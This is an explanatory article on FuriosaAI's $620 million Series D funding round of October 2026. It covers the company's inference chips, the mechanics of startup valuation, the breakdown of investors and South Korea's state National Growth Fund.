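# FuriosaAI's $620 million Series D of October 2026

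## FuriosaAI, its chips and how a funding round works

FuriosaAI is a South Korean company that designs chips for running trained AI models. On 29 October 2026 it announced in Seoul that it had raised $620 million (820 billion won) in a Series D, the fourth main lettered round in which a private company sells new shares to investors. The total was well above the company's original target, according to 전 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, 8200억 시리즈D 투자유치…기업가치 3.8조*. The round valued the company at about $2.9 billion (3.8 trillion won). That is roughly four times its July 2025 valuation of $735 million, according to Peddie (2026), in *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*. The largest investor was the National Growth Fund, a South Korean state and private fund for strategic industries, which invested $280 million (370 billion won). FuriosaAI plans to spend the money on making more of its current chip, RNGD,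 on the chip's software, and on a third-generation chip it is developing with the American chip company Broadcom.

### The founders and their market

Three engineers who had worked at AMD, Qualcomm and Samsung founded FuriosaAI in 2017, according to FuriosaAI (2024). One came from hardware, one from software and one from algorithms, according to Built In's company profile, *FuriosaAI*. June Paik, the chief executive, started the company with Hanjoon Kim, who later became chief technology officer. Both had designed chips at AMD and Samsung. TechSpot, citing a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that Paik settled on AI while watching Stanford University's online courses on the subject during months in bed with a torn Achilles tendon. The company's first outside funding, a little under $1 million, ran out quickly. Paik took out loans, and in 2019 the company held back its executives' salaries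 for months to avoid accepting a lower valuation in its next round.

Many people advised the founders to make chips for connected household and industrial devices, where they would face less competition. Paik disagreed. In KED Global's *AI chip venture set to challenge Nvidia, Intel, Google* (2019), he conceded that Intel's market for general-purpose processors might be impossible to enter, but said of chips for data centres and self-driving cars, "We're at the same starting point as Nvidia and Google." That was generous to FuriosaAI, because Google had been using its own AI chip in its data centres since 2015 and Nvidia already sold one for the kind of work FuriosaAI planned to target.

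That work is inference, the use of a finished AI model. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which determine its output for a given input. To train a model, a developer runs it over an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. During inference, the parameters stay fixed while the model takes in a question or an image and produces an answer.

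Training and inference make different demands on hardware. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, constantly exchanging results, for weeks or months. Inference on a modest model needs far less hardware. FuriosaAI gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with eight billion parameters, which fits on a single RNGD card. But a developer trains each version of a model once, while inference happens every time anybody uses it, so the cost of inference rises with the number of users and the length of the answers. Small savings in electricity per answer add up over the life of a popular service.

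Most of this work runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), a market Nvidia dominates. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at the same time, and neural networks need much the same thing. An NPU (neural processing unit) is a chip built only for AI calculations, and Korean companies and newspapers generally use the term for chips such as FuriosaAI's. The argument for an NPU is that leaving out everything AI does not need lets the chip produce the same results with less electricity. The two kinds of chip differ less than their names suggest, because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have for years contained circuits that do only the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Any power saving therefore has to be measured chip by chip.

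### Warboy and RNGD

FuriosaAI has brought two chips to market. The first, Warboy, came out in 2021 and runs the computer-vision models of that time, for tasks such as recognising objects, reading printed text and working out the position of a person's limbs. In September 2021 FuriosaAI reported Warboy's results in MLPerf, an industry-wide set of speed tests. Seon (2021), in *Korean startup FuriosaAI's Warboy overtakes Nvidia*, reported that Warboy had about 1.5 times the performance of Nvidia's T4 in object detection and image classification. The T4 was three years old by then, but it cost two and a half to three times as much as Warboy. FuriosaAI planned to start selling Warboy in the first half of 2022. In April 2023 SEMIFIVE, a design-services company whose platform FuriosaAI had used for the chip, announced the start of mass production. Warboy was already in use in one large Korean cloud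 data centre.

RNGD (pronounced "renegade") is FuriosaAI's chip for language models. Paik showed it in August 2024 at Hot Chips, an annual conference for processor designers held at Stanford. The company then expected wider availability in early 2025, but volume production did not begin until January 2026, when FuriosaAI received a first delivery of 4,000 cards, according to its *RNGD Enters Mass Production* (2026). The card's rated power has risen from 150 watts at the unveiling to 180 watts now.

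| | Warboy | RNGD |
|---|---|---|
| First results or showing | 2021 | 2024 |
| Start of mass production | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Main use | Computer vision | Language models |
| Manufacturer and process | Samsung, 14 nm | TSMC, 5 nm |
| Peak speed, 8-bit arithmetic | 64 trillion operations a second | 512 trillion operations a second |
| Memory on the chip itself | 32 MB | 256 MB |
| Memory beside the chip | 16 GB, ordinary (LPDDR4X) | 48 GB, high-bandwidth (HBM3) |
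| Speed of that memory | 66 GB a second | 1,500 GB a second |
| Power | 40–60 W | 180 W |

Between the two chips, peak arithmetic speed rose eightfold and memory speed almost 23-fold. Memory speed rose more because language models are much larger than image models. According to FuriosaAI's documentation, Warboy's 32 megabytes of on-chip memory can hold most of the major image models whole, so the processor seldom has to wait for data from outside the chip. A language model with billions of parameters takes up gigabytes, so it has to be stored in separate memory, and the processor has to keep fetching it from there.

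HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is designed for this situation. Manufacturers stack several memory chips, place the stack right beside the processor, and join the two with a very large number of short connections. Reading 16 gigabytes takes about a quarter of a second at Warboy's memory speed and about a hundredth of a second at RNGD's. FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card* lists 48 gigabytes of HBM3, the third main generation of HBM, and names the Korean memory maker SK hynix among the company's partners.

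Better software also improved Warboy's results. FuriosaAI submitted its first MLPerf scores within three weeks of getting the chip back from the factory, and the same hardware performed 113% better in its next submission. The company credits improvements to its compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip. The first version of the software had therefore reached less than half of the achievable speed, which helps explain why the company plans to spend the new money on software as well as production.

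### Who makes the chips

FuriosaAI is a fabless company, which means it designs chips but owns no factory to make them. It pays foundries, which manufacture chips to their customers' designs. Samsung's foundry business made Warboy. TSMC of Taiwan makes RNGD, using a 5-nanometre process according to FuriosaAI's developer documentation. A smaller number of nanometres means a newer process that packs more circuitry into the same area. ASUS, the Taiwanese computer maker, then mounts the finished chips on cards that slot into a server, Digital Today reported when production began.

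The arrangement spares a young company the cost of a factory, which for advanced chips runs to many billions of dollars. The company still needs a lot of cash, because it must pay years of salaries and fees to design a chip before it has anything to sell. Once production starts, it has to pay for wafers, memory and assembly before its customers pay for the cards. To double output, it needs roughly twice as much money for production in advance.

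South Korea's fabless sector was weak when FuriosaAI started. The country's chip industry concentrated on memory, and in 2019 KED Global put the country's share of the non-memory chip market at 3%. FuriosaAI was then the only Korean fabless startup making NPUs.

### Why demand for inference hardware grew

Inference chips were still a speculative business in 2019, but by 2026 they attracted large-scale investment. Tae Yoon-seon, an analyst at the Korean brokerage KB Securities, said in Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026) that the AI infrastructure market was shifting its focus from training to inference as generative AI spread, along with models that handle images and sound as well as text. Demand for inference also grows because a single request can need far more computation than a question to an early chatbot did. Many newer models write out long passages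 of working before they answer, and an AI agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task.

Buyers are looking beyond Nvidia because of cost and electricity use. Hess (2026), in *SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference*, linked growing inference workloads to a search for alternatives to Nvidia's expensive GPUs. SambaNova, another maker of AI chips, was then discussing a funding round of $800 million to $1 billion. On the day of FuriosaAI's announcement, Dina (2026), in *FuriosaAI Series D*, cited Bloomberg reporting that investors also want chips that use less energy.

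FuriosaAI claims that the vast majority of companies' own data centres are air-cooled and allow at most 15 kilowatts for each rack, the tall frame that holds a stack of servers. Its own server holds eight RNGD cards and draws 3 kilowatts, so a 15-kilowatt rack can power five servers, or 40 cards. A company whose racks are already at their limit cannot install hotter chips without new power lines or liquid cooling. FuriosaAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells servers that fit within the limit, but Peddie also observes that many corporate data centres cap the power of each rack.

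Much of the testimony about demand for inference chips comes from companies with a stake in it. When the American chip company Groq raised $750 million in 2025, it put "as Inference Demand Surges" in the headline of its press release. FuriosaAI used almost the same phrase a year later in the announcement that appears in Design & Reuse's *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*. The sums raised are stronger evidence than the headlines because investors put their own money at risk. But they only show what investors expect, and an investor who expects a large market for inference chips can still be wrong about which company will supply it.

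### How a priced round works

A private company has no stock market price, so when it raises money it has to agree on a price with its investors. Startups usually do this several times, starting with a small seed round and continuing with Series A, Series B and so on. Sometimes they add a "bridge" round to fund the company until the next one. The letters show the order of the rounds and don't imply any particular size.

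A hypothetical company has 80 million shares. Its owners and a group of investors agree that it is worth $80 million before any new cash comes in. This is its pre-money valuation, and it makes each share worth $1. The company then creates 20 million new shares and sells them to the investors for $20 million. The new cash raises the company's worth to $100 million, which is its post-money valuation. The investors now hold 20 million of the 100 million shares, or 20%.

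Two sums cover every simple case:

- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money
- new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

Dividing by the pre-money figure is an easy mistake, and here it would give 25%.

The earlier owners sell no shares in such a round, but their percentages fall. A founder with 40 million shares might own half of the company before the round and 40% afterwards. At the agreed price, the founder's shares are worth $40 million both before and after. Investors call this fall in percentage dilution, and the founder loses no money from it as long as the price of the new shares reflects the company's actual value.

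Comparing one round with the next takes more care, because each post-money valuation includes the cash just raised. Suppose that a year later the same company agrees on a pre-money valuation of $150 million and raises another $50 million. Its post-money valuation is $200 million, twice that of the previous round. But the 100 million existing shares were worth $150 million going into the new round, or $1.50 each, so somebody who bought at $1 has made 50%. The other $50 million of the increase is the new investors' money.

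This kind of valuation is also calculated from the sale of a fairly small part of the company. In the invented company's first round, a few investors paid $20 million for a fifth of it, and the $100 million valuation assumes that every other share is worth the same as theirs. The other shares are often worth less, because startup investors commonly receive preferred shares, which carry rights that the founders' and employees' ordinary shares lack. Typically, these include the right to get their money back first if the company is sold. If the invented company sold for only $50 million after its first round, investors with that right would collect $20 million, instead of the $10 million they would get from an equal split, and leave $30 million for everyone else. Because of that protection, investors may agree to a higher headline price than they would pay for ordinary shares.

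## Who supplied the $620 million

FuriosaAI was looking for the money by January 2026, when it received its first 4,000 RNGD cards. Bloomberg reported on 19 January that the company wanted $300 million to $500 million and had hired the investment banks Morgan Stanley and Korea's Mirae Asset Securities to help it close the round. The report did not include a valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer FuriosaAI reportedly raising up to $500M* (2026). Such banks approach possible investors, give them the company's figures and run the negotiations, usually for a percentage of the money raised.

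Even the bottom of that range was more than the $246 million FuriosaAI had raised in total as of July 2025, after a bridge round that followed its Series C. The Series D raised two and a half times as much as all the earlier rounds together.

The banks could also offer investors a likely stock market listing, which would let them sell their shares without waiting for somebody to buy the whole company. SiliconANGLE described the round as possibly the last before FuriosaAI listed, which it expected in 2027. By the end of February, KoreaTechDesk was reporting a slightly later window, 2027 to 2028, and a fundraising target of up to 700 billion won, or about $530 million at the exchange rate implied by the final figures. That is close to the top of the January range, so the two reports may refer to the same maximum.

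The final 820 billion won ($620 million) was 17% above the February target. In dollars, it was 24% above the top of the January range and more than double the bottom. FuriosaAI has not published its original target, so the exact overshoot is unknown.

### Which investors committed first

The dates of two commitments are public, both from Korean public institutions. By early June the National Growth Fund had decided to invest in FuriosaAI, the chip company Rebellions and the AI model developer Upstage, according to *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* (유, 2026). On 30 June the Export-Import Bank of Korea, a state bank that finances Korean companies' foreign business, announced that it would invest 20 billion won (about $15 million) in FuriosaAI, according to *수은, 퓨리오사AI에 200억 직접투자...첫 벤처기업 지분투자* (문, 2026). FuriosaAI announced the completed round four months later.

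The order in which investors committed matters for judging how much private demand there was. The National Growth Fund supplied $280 million and the other investors $340 million, which is within the January range but near its bottom. Some of the others may have joined because the fund had already decided to invest, so FuriosaAI might not have reached its target without it. A private investor takes less risk in a chip company once a state fund has agreed to pay for much of its production and development. In the announcement that Design & Reuse carried, FuriosaAI credited the fund with helping to speed up the round. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the $340 million the others would have invested without the fund.

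### The breakdown

FuriosaAI gave dollar amounts for some investors and group totals for others. The table adds the Export-Import Bank's investment, taken from the bank's June announcement. The won amounts for Korea Development Bank, UAMCO and the international investors are converted from dollars at the round's rate of about 1,320 won to the dollar.

| Source of the money | Dollars | Won | Share of the round |
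|---|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | $280 million | 370 billion | 45% |
| Existing shareholders | $125 million | 170 billion | 20% |
| *of which Korea Development Bank* | *$22 million* | *about 29 billion* | *4%* |
| International investors | $110 million | about 145 billion | 18% |
| UAMCO | $30 million | about 40 billion | 5% |
| Export-Import Bank of Korea | about $15 million | 20 billion | 2% |
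| Hanwha Asset Management and others | about $60 million | about 75 billion | 10% |

The last row shows what remains in each column after subtracting the other amounts. FuriosaAI's own dollar figures leave about $75 million unexplained, and the Export-Import Bank accounts for $15 million of that. The only other new Korean investor that FuriosaAI named is Hanwha Asset Management, a fund manager in the Korean conglomerate Hanwha. It can have invested no more than UAMCO's $30 million, because FuriosaAI described UAMCO as the largest new domestic investor after the National Growth Fund. Roughly $30 million or more of the remaining $60 million therefore seems to have come from investors that FuriosaAI did not name. The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be several million dollars larger or smaller.

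The National Growth Fund, Korea Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank together supplied about $317 million, or 51% of the round. The taxpayer's share was slightly smaller, because the National Growth Fund combines state and private money. Foreign investors supplied less than a fifth, although FuriosaAI listed them ahead of the National Growth Fund in the subtitle of its announcement.

The $620 million is the total that all investors put into FuriosaAI. A similar figure in the Korean press, 620 billion won, is the amount the National Growth Fund approved in 2026 for FuriosaAI and Rebellions together, according to 이데일리's *AI기업 두곳에 쏠린 첨단기금..몸값 더 오를까 의구심 고개* (2026). The fund's approval is worth about $470 million.

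### The foreign investors

FuriosaAI named six international investors but gave only their combined total, $110 million. The largest was Infinitum, an American investment firm that specialises in AI chips. If the six supplied the whole $110 million, they invested about $18 million each on average, and Infinitum must have invested more than that.

Infinitum's main credential is an earlier investment in the chip company Groq. Having watched another young company try to sell against Nvidia, it should be better than most investors at judging FuriosaAI's chances. 전 reported that Infinitum had led a large investment in Groq, but did not say which one. BlackRock Private Equity Partners led Groq's $640 million Series D, according to Fenwick, a law firm that worked on the deal, and Fenwick did not list Infinitum among the participants. Infinitum may have led a different Groq deal, or 전 may have overstated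 its role.

John Yetimoglu, Infinitum's chief investment officer, gave his reasons for investing in FuriosaAI's announcement. He said that few companies take an advanced AI chip from design to volume production, as FuriosaAI had, and that it had also won production deployments at Samsung SDS and LG Group. Investors seldom criticise a company in its own press release, so his praise is weak evidence. His reasons are more informative because both concern things FuriosaAI had already done by October.

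QUDA Capital Partners, from Singapore, has the closest personal link to Nvidia. Its founder, Charlie Foo, held senior positions at Nvidia and at Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking equipment that Nvidia bought in 2020. His roles included vice president and general manager for enterprise business in Asia-Pacific. He therefore knows many of the companies FuriosaAI wants as customers, and how Nvidia sells to them. FuriosaAI set up a Singapore subsidiary in September 2026 to pursue the Asia-Pacific market.

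Foo is also principal adviser to FuriosaAI. The role gives him better information than an outside investor has, but it makes his firm's investment a weaker independent endorsement. FuriosaAI has not disclosed what it pays him, or whether he became an adviser before his firm decided to invest.

Cisco Investments is the venture arm of Cisco Systems, the American maker of networking equipment. Large companies run such arms partly for profit and partly to learn about technology that might affect their main business. Cisco sells to the corporate data centres that FuriosaAI is targeting, so it could become a valuable sales partner, but a venture investment does not commit it to buy or sell FuriosaAI's cards. Cisco Investments also joined the Series D of Groq, a competing maker of inference chips, so its investment in FuriosaAI does not necessarily mean it expects FuriosaAI to win.

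The other three international investors are NeoFort Holding of Abu Dhabi and two American technology investors, Jericho Capital and Worldline Capital. FuriosaAI gave no details of what they would contribute beyond money. They are based in two regions where the company has yet to prove itself, the Middle East and the United States. In February, KoreaTechDesk cited industry commentary that FuriosaAI's expansion to the largest data-centre operators in those regions was uncertain. A local shareholder can arrange introductions, but the operators will still test the chip against Nvidia's before they order it.

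### The shareholders who invested again

Existing shareholders invested $125 million, as much as FuriosaAI raised in its entire bridge round of July 2025. More than 40 institutions took part in that round, according to Wowtale (2025). Korea Development Bank, a state bank, invested 30 billion won ($21.7 million) in the bridge round and another $22 million in the Series D. Industrial Bank of Korea, which is also state-backed, invested 21 billion won ($15.1 million) in the bridge round together with its securities and venture capital affiliates. The two banking groups supplied 30% of the bridge round, so FuriosaAI already depended heavily on public institutions before the National Growth Fund invested.

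FuriosaAI's three seed investors, NAVER, DSC Investment and KDB Capital, all invested again. NAVER runs South Korea's largest search engine. It made its seed investment through NAVER D2SF, its arm for very young companies, and invested this time through NAVER Ventures, which works from Silicon Valley. Yong Jung Park, a general partner there, said the firm could add most value by helping FuriosaAI grow in North America. DSC Investment, a Korean venture capital firm, first backed FuriosaAI in 2017 and has joined every round since. KDB Capital is an investment and lending subsidiary of the state-owned Korea Development Bank, which has therefore been connected to FuriosaAI since the company first raised outside money.

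Two newer shareholders, the venture firm Nextrans and Kakao Investment, joined in the bridge round and increased their commitments in the Series D. Kakao Investment belongs to Kakao, which runs South Korea's most popular messaging app.

Existing shareholders usually know more about a company than new investors do, because they receive its accounts and have seen whether earlier forecasts came true. So it is a good sign when they invest more after watching the company closely for a year. But they also have a reason to support a high price, because it raises the value at which they can record the shares they already own. And if the company needs cash to fill its orders, they put their earlier investment at risk by refusing to contribute.

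Investors with no earlier holding, no public mandate and no other tie to FuriosaAI would provide the purest market test. The clearest examples are the foreign firms other than QUDA, and together they supplied somewhat less than $110 million. UAMCO (United Asset Management Company), which Korean banks set up to buy bad loans, and Hanwha Asset Management arguably belong with them. Adding UAMCO's $30 million and up to $30 million from Hanwha brings the total to at most about $170 million, or 27% of the round. Some of the unnamed investors may also qualify.

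### The terms

The Export-Import Bank agreed to buy redeemable convertible preferred shares. 문 explains that holders of such shares can, within a set period, either ask for their investment back or convert the shares into ordinary ones.

The choice protects the investor if the company does badly. For example, if the bank's 20 billion won of shares would be worth 50 billion won as ordinary shares after a successful listing, the bank would convert them. If they would be worth only 8 billion won, it would do better to ask for its 20 billion won back. However, Korean company law allows a company to redeem such shares only out of its profits, so if the company has made no profit, the investor has to wait or convert.

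Korean venture investors routinely use this kind of share, so the others in the round may well have received it too. FuriosaAI has not said so, and investors in the same round sometimes get different terms. The company also has not disclosed how many ordinary shares each preferred share converts into, whether that number increases if a later round or the listing is priced lower, or who gets paid first if the company is sold.

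Investors who supply this much money often ask for a board seat or the right to veto major decisions such as a sale. FuriosaAI also has not said whether the National Growth Fund or any other investor received either. A veto could matter because foreign companies have shown interest in buying FuriosaAI. It reportedly turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in March 2025. The talks broke down over strategy and organisation after the takeover rather than price, according to a Korean newspaper report relayed by Verdict. If a similar offer came now, the outcome might depend on whether the National Growth Fund, a state fund, could block the sale.

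It is also unclear whether FuriosaAI received the whole $620 million. In many late rounds, early investors or employees sell some of their own shares to new investors and keep the proceeds. If existing holders had sold $50 million of shares in this round, FuriosaAI would have received $570 million. Its seed investors may have wanted to sell, because they invested nine years ago and venture funds usually have to return money to their backers after about ten. But FuriosaAI described the money as new capital for production, software and its next chip, which suggests that most or all of it paid for new shares.

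## How the South Korean government came to be the largest investor

The National Growth Fund was less than six months old when it approved its investment in FuriosaAI, but the idea behind it was older. As leader of South Korea's Democratic Party, Lee Jae Myung had called for a national fund to build a "Korean Nvidia", with money from the government, pension funds, companies and the general public. According to Bizhankook's *Can a 'Korean NVIDIA' National Fund Succeed?*, the rival People Power Party objected that it was unclear who would be accountable if the fund-raising failed. On 14 April 2025, while seeking his party's presidential nomination, Lee visited FuriosaAI in Seoul and met Paik.

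Lee won the election that June. An amendment to the Korea Development Bank Act, promulgated on 9 September 2025, gave the new fund its legal basis, and the government launched the fund on 11 December.

### Where the fund gets its money

The original plan for the National Growth Fund was 150 trillion won over five years, or about $114 billion at the exchange rate implied by FuriosaAI's round. Half comes from the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund, a state fund managed by Korea Development Bank. It borrows by selling government-guaranteed bonds, according to the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025). The other 75 trillion won should come from financial companies, pension funds and individuals, whose participation is voluntary. The National Growth Fund is therefore a programme in which a state fund invests and looks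 for private partners, and its published totals often include the partners' money as well as the state fund's.

Buying shares in a startup with borrowed money is awkward because bondholders expect interest every year, while a loss-making company pays no dividends. Korea Development Bank therefore contributes enough to cover the interest, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025). If the bonds paid 3%, for example, holding 370 billion won of FuriosaAI shares would cost about 11 billion won ($8 million) a year until the fund could sell them.

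The government also set aside 1 trillion won ($760 million) from its 2026 budget to absorb losses before other investors do. For example, if the state puts 20 billion won into a project, private investors put in 80 billion, and the project loses 30 billion, the state loses its entire 20 billion and the private investors lose the other 10 billion.

In April 2026 the commission said that public money would take the first losses in high-risk projects and in those needing patient capital, meaning money that can wait many years for a return. A young chip company seems to fit both descriptions. FuriosaAI has not disclosed whether the fund agreed to take the first losses on this investment. If it did, the other investors' $340 million was at less risk than it appears.

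In July 2026 the commission raised the programme's five-year total to 200 trillion won ($152 billion), according to *국민성장펀드 200조로 늘려 매년 10조씩 더…우주항공 등도 지원* (강, 2026).

### Who decides, and how the fund invests

The Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, sets the programme's policy and announces its decisions. Korea Development Bank runs the secretariat that does the preparatory work. An investment deliberation committee and a fund management deliberation committee form the two levels of decision-making. A strategy committee of outside experts advises on general direction but has no vote on individual investments.

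The committees can support a company in four ways. The amounts below come from the original 150 trillion won plan.

| Method | Planned over five years | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct investment | 15 trillion won ($11 billion) | The fund buys shares in a company it has chosen |
| Indirect investment | 35 trillion won ($27 billion) | Private managers choose the companies |
| Infrastructure | 50 trillion won ($38 billion) | The fund helps pay for projects such as data centres |
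| Low-interest loans | 50 trillion won ($38 billion) | Companies borrow at around 2% and repay the money |

FuriosaAI received a direct investment, which gave the fund shares in the company. On the day the committee approved it, the battery-materials company L&F Plus got a 12-year loan of 220 billion won ($167 million). L&F Plus has to repay that money with interest even if its new factory makes no profit, and the lenders earn only the interest however well the factory does. The worth of the fund's FuriosaAI shares rises and falls with the company's value, and the fund could lose everything it invested if FuriosaAI fails. A loan would have suited FuriosaAI badly because a company with small sales has little income from which to pay interest.

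With indirect investment, private managers selected for the job choose the companies, and the committee does not approve each deal, according to Edaily's *국민성장펀드 정책성펀드, 7.2조 규모로 조기 결성* (2026). These are "blind" funds, in which investors commit their money before the manager has picked any companies. By 2 December 2026, 17 of them had raised 7.18 trillion won ($5.4 billion), well above their target, according to 박 (2026), *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화*. Any bad investment by these funds would be a private manager's choice, whereas a public committee chose FuriosaAI by name.

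### The FuriosaAI decision

On 11 February 2026, the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, toured FuriosaAI's server room before a meeting there on how to help AI chip companies grow. In April, Asia Business Daily's *300 Billion to Be Injected* reported that the National Growth Fund was strongly considering FuriosaAI for its next direct investment. The article put the expected combined investment from the fund and Korea Development Bank at around 300 billion won ($227 million).

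Lee Eog-weon, chairman of the Financial Services Commission, visited FuriosaAI on 12 May and met the heads of other Korean AI companies there. He said the fund had approved 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) of investment in AI between January and April, according to the commission's *FSC Chairman visits Furiosa AI headquarters and holds talks* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *Lee Okwon Visits FuriosaAI* (2026) reported that FuriosaAI's case was still under consideration.

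The investment committee approved the investment 16 days later, on 28 May. The state would contribute 400 billion won ($303 million), a third more than the newspaper had expected in April. FuriosaAI had begun mass production but was not yet selling chips on a large scale. According to Digital Today's *National Growth Fund bets 800 billion won on FuriosaAI*, the committee wanted policy finance (loans and investments made for government aims) to support the company until it was, and to help it become a leading company worldwide.

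The fund's 370 billion won ($280 million) was unchanged when FuriosaAI announced the completed round five months later.

### The 800 billion won in the headlines

Many readers will have seen a much larger figure. One example is Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*, and Financial News also put 800 billion won ($606 million) in its headline. That was the planned size of the whole round. The plan had three parts:

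- 370 billion won from the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund
- 30 billion won from Korea Development Bank
- 400 billion won that FuriosaAI still had to raise from private investors

The final round came very close to this plan. Investors other than the state fund and Korea Development Bank supplied about 421 billion won, with 20 billion from the Export-Import Bank and about 401 billion from everyone else. FuriosaAI raised far more than its original target, but only 20 billion won more than the May plan, the same amount that the Export-Import Bank invested.

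The "private" half of the plan was also expected to include a state-owned investor, KDB Capital, which belongs to Korea Development Bank. Digital Today listed it alongside Naver, Korea Investment Partners, Woori Financial Group, Hanwha Asset Management and some overseas investors. Korea Investment Partners and Woori are not on 전's list of the October investors, though either could be among those FuriosaAI left unnamed.

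The commission counts other deals in the same way, so adding up its announcements would overestimate how much the state is spending. In November 2026 it approved a "direct investment" of 440.8 billion won ($334 million) in a Hyundai Motor Group computing company. Hyundai affiliates were to pay 224.8 billion won of that and the state fund 216 billion, according to 도 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*.

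### The state's share of the round

The National Growth Fund and Korea Development Bank supplied $302 million, or 49% of the round, and the Export-Import Bank's investment brings the government's disclosed share of the round to 51%. The fund mixes public and private money, but all of the 370 billion won it invested in FuriosaAI came from its state-guaranteed half, so all of the 51% is public money.

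The true share is probably a little higher. KDB Capital invested again, but FuriosaAI did not publish the amount. Industrial Bank of Korea and its affiliates were shareholders from the 2025 round, and it is not clear whether they took part this time.

UAMCO, which invested $30 million, is harder to classify because it is owned by a group of Korean banks, most of them commercial but some state-owned. Counting its whole investment as state money would overstate the public share, at about 56%.

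State institutions supplied half the money in this round. At the post-money valuation of 3.8 trillion won, the National Growth Fund's investment equals a 9.7% stake in FuriosaAI, and the three disclosed public investments together equal 11%. Korea Development Bank and its subsidiary also hold shares from earlier rounds. The state is therefore a large minority shareholder, but it does not have enough votes to run the company on its own.

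### Why the Export-Import Bank had never done this before

The Export-Import Bank of Korea had never bought shares directly in a startup, mainly because, until June 2026, the law let it invest only in companies to which it had already given a loan or a guarantee. Startups seldom qualified for either, because a bank that lends to exporters looks for steady income or assets it can claim if the borrower defaults.

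A revised law removed that condition when it took full effect on 24 June, 문 reports. The bank announced its FuriosaAI investment six days later, the first under the new power. The bank must have done much of the preparation before the law took effect, so the timing is better evidence that the government was eager to use the power than that it had suddenly discovered FuriosaAI's merits. The revision also lets the bank hold more than 15% of the voting shares when it invests directly in a startup or a small company, and invest through a wider range of venture funds.

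### Rebellions, Upstage and the plan for 2027

FuriosaAI was the third company to receive a direct investment from the National Growth Fund. The first was Rebellions, another Korean NPU designer. The fund's management committee approved 250 billion won for Rebellions on 26 March 2026 as part of a project to foster a "K-Nvidia", according to Digital Today.

The second was Upstage, an AI model developer founded in 2020. Only 100 billion of the 560 billion won invested in it came from the state fund, according to Digital Today's *National AI computing centre to get Public Growth Fund investment*, though The Korea Times' *Gov't to inject $380.6 mil. into Korean AI startup Upstage* (2026) attributed the full amount to the government. The government wanted "sovereign AI", AI that a country can build and run without depending on foreign companies.

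| Company | Approved in 2026 | From the state fund | Total announced | State fund's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions | 26 March | 250 billion won ($189 million) | 640 billion won ($485 million) | 39% |
| Upstage | 30 April | 100 billion won ($76 million) | 560 billion won ($424 million) | 18% |
| FuriosaAI | 28 May | 370 billion won ($280 million) | 800 billion won ($606 million) | 46% |

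FuriosaAI received more than the other two combined, and the state fund supplied a larger share of its round than of theirs. The three announced amounts total 2 trillion won, of which the fund itself supplied 720 billion ($545 million).

On 1 December 2026 the commission said the National Growth Fund would put over 10 trillion won ($7.55 billion) into AI-related industries in 2027. The fund had provided over 8 trillion won ($6 billion) in the first 11 months of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026), which uses another English name for the fund. These figures include loans and infrastructure as well as shares, so they do not imply many more investments like the one in FuriosaAI.

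### Would it make South Korea less dependent on Nvidia?

Supporters of the investment want South Korea to have computing power that no foreign supplier can cut off or reprice at will. 유 pointed out that Upstage, Rebellions and FuriosaAI all make underlying technology, and none is mainly a chatbot or agent business. People in the industry read this as a decision to build infrastructure first and reduce the country's reliance on Nvidia.

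FuriosaAI can deliver only part of that. It controls the design of its RNGD chip but relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture it, and it relies on the American company Broadcom for its next chip. A Korean design gives customers another seller to bargain with, but it would not protect them if factories in Taiwan stopped production.

The National Growth Fund is also paying for the GPUs that FuriosaAI hopes to replace. The Hyundai company it backed in November will buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other affiliates for work on self-driving cars and robots. The fund is contributing 216 billion won in shares and 1 trillion won in loans, more than three times its investment in FuriosaAI. Developing such systems involves training models, a large part of the country's AI computing that FuriosaAI's chips don't address because they are for inference.

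### Would private investors have paid for it?

During his May visit, Lee Eog-weon mainly argued that AI companies need patient capital because they rarely produce quick results, according to Digital Today's *FSC steps up sovereign AI drive with advanced industry outreach*. FuriosaAI's history partly supports his argument. In the 2025 bridge round, more than 40 institutions invested an average of only about $3 million each. Korean private investors were willing to back the company, but in amounts too small to pay for both mass production and a new chip.

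American investors have taken larger risks on AI chip companies. Groq raised $640 million and then $750 million without a state fund as its main backer. The shortage of capital therefore seems specific to the Korean market, and FuriosaAI might have filled the gap abroad by accepting a lower valuation or selling itself to Meta. Whether the public should pay to avoid either outcome depends on how much it values keeping the company Korean.

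Supporters of more state investment disagree about how to do it. Kim Sang-bong, an economics professor at Hansung University, warned that financially weak companies might use cheap state loans to replace old debts instead of growing. He called for more direct investment, with stricter standards for choosing companies, in Daum's *Gov't, private sector launch joint $102 billion fund*.

Chisung Song, a business professor at Wonkwang University, would prefer the state to invest through a fund of funds, which gives money to several private funds and lets them choose the companies. Song (2026), in *What Are the Challenges for Successful Implementation of the National Growth Fund*, also asked for strict internal controls. A fund of funds would spare officials from choosing companies, a task for which they have no obvious skill. The programme already partly follows this approach, since the original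 plan gave indirect investment more than twice as much money as direct investment.

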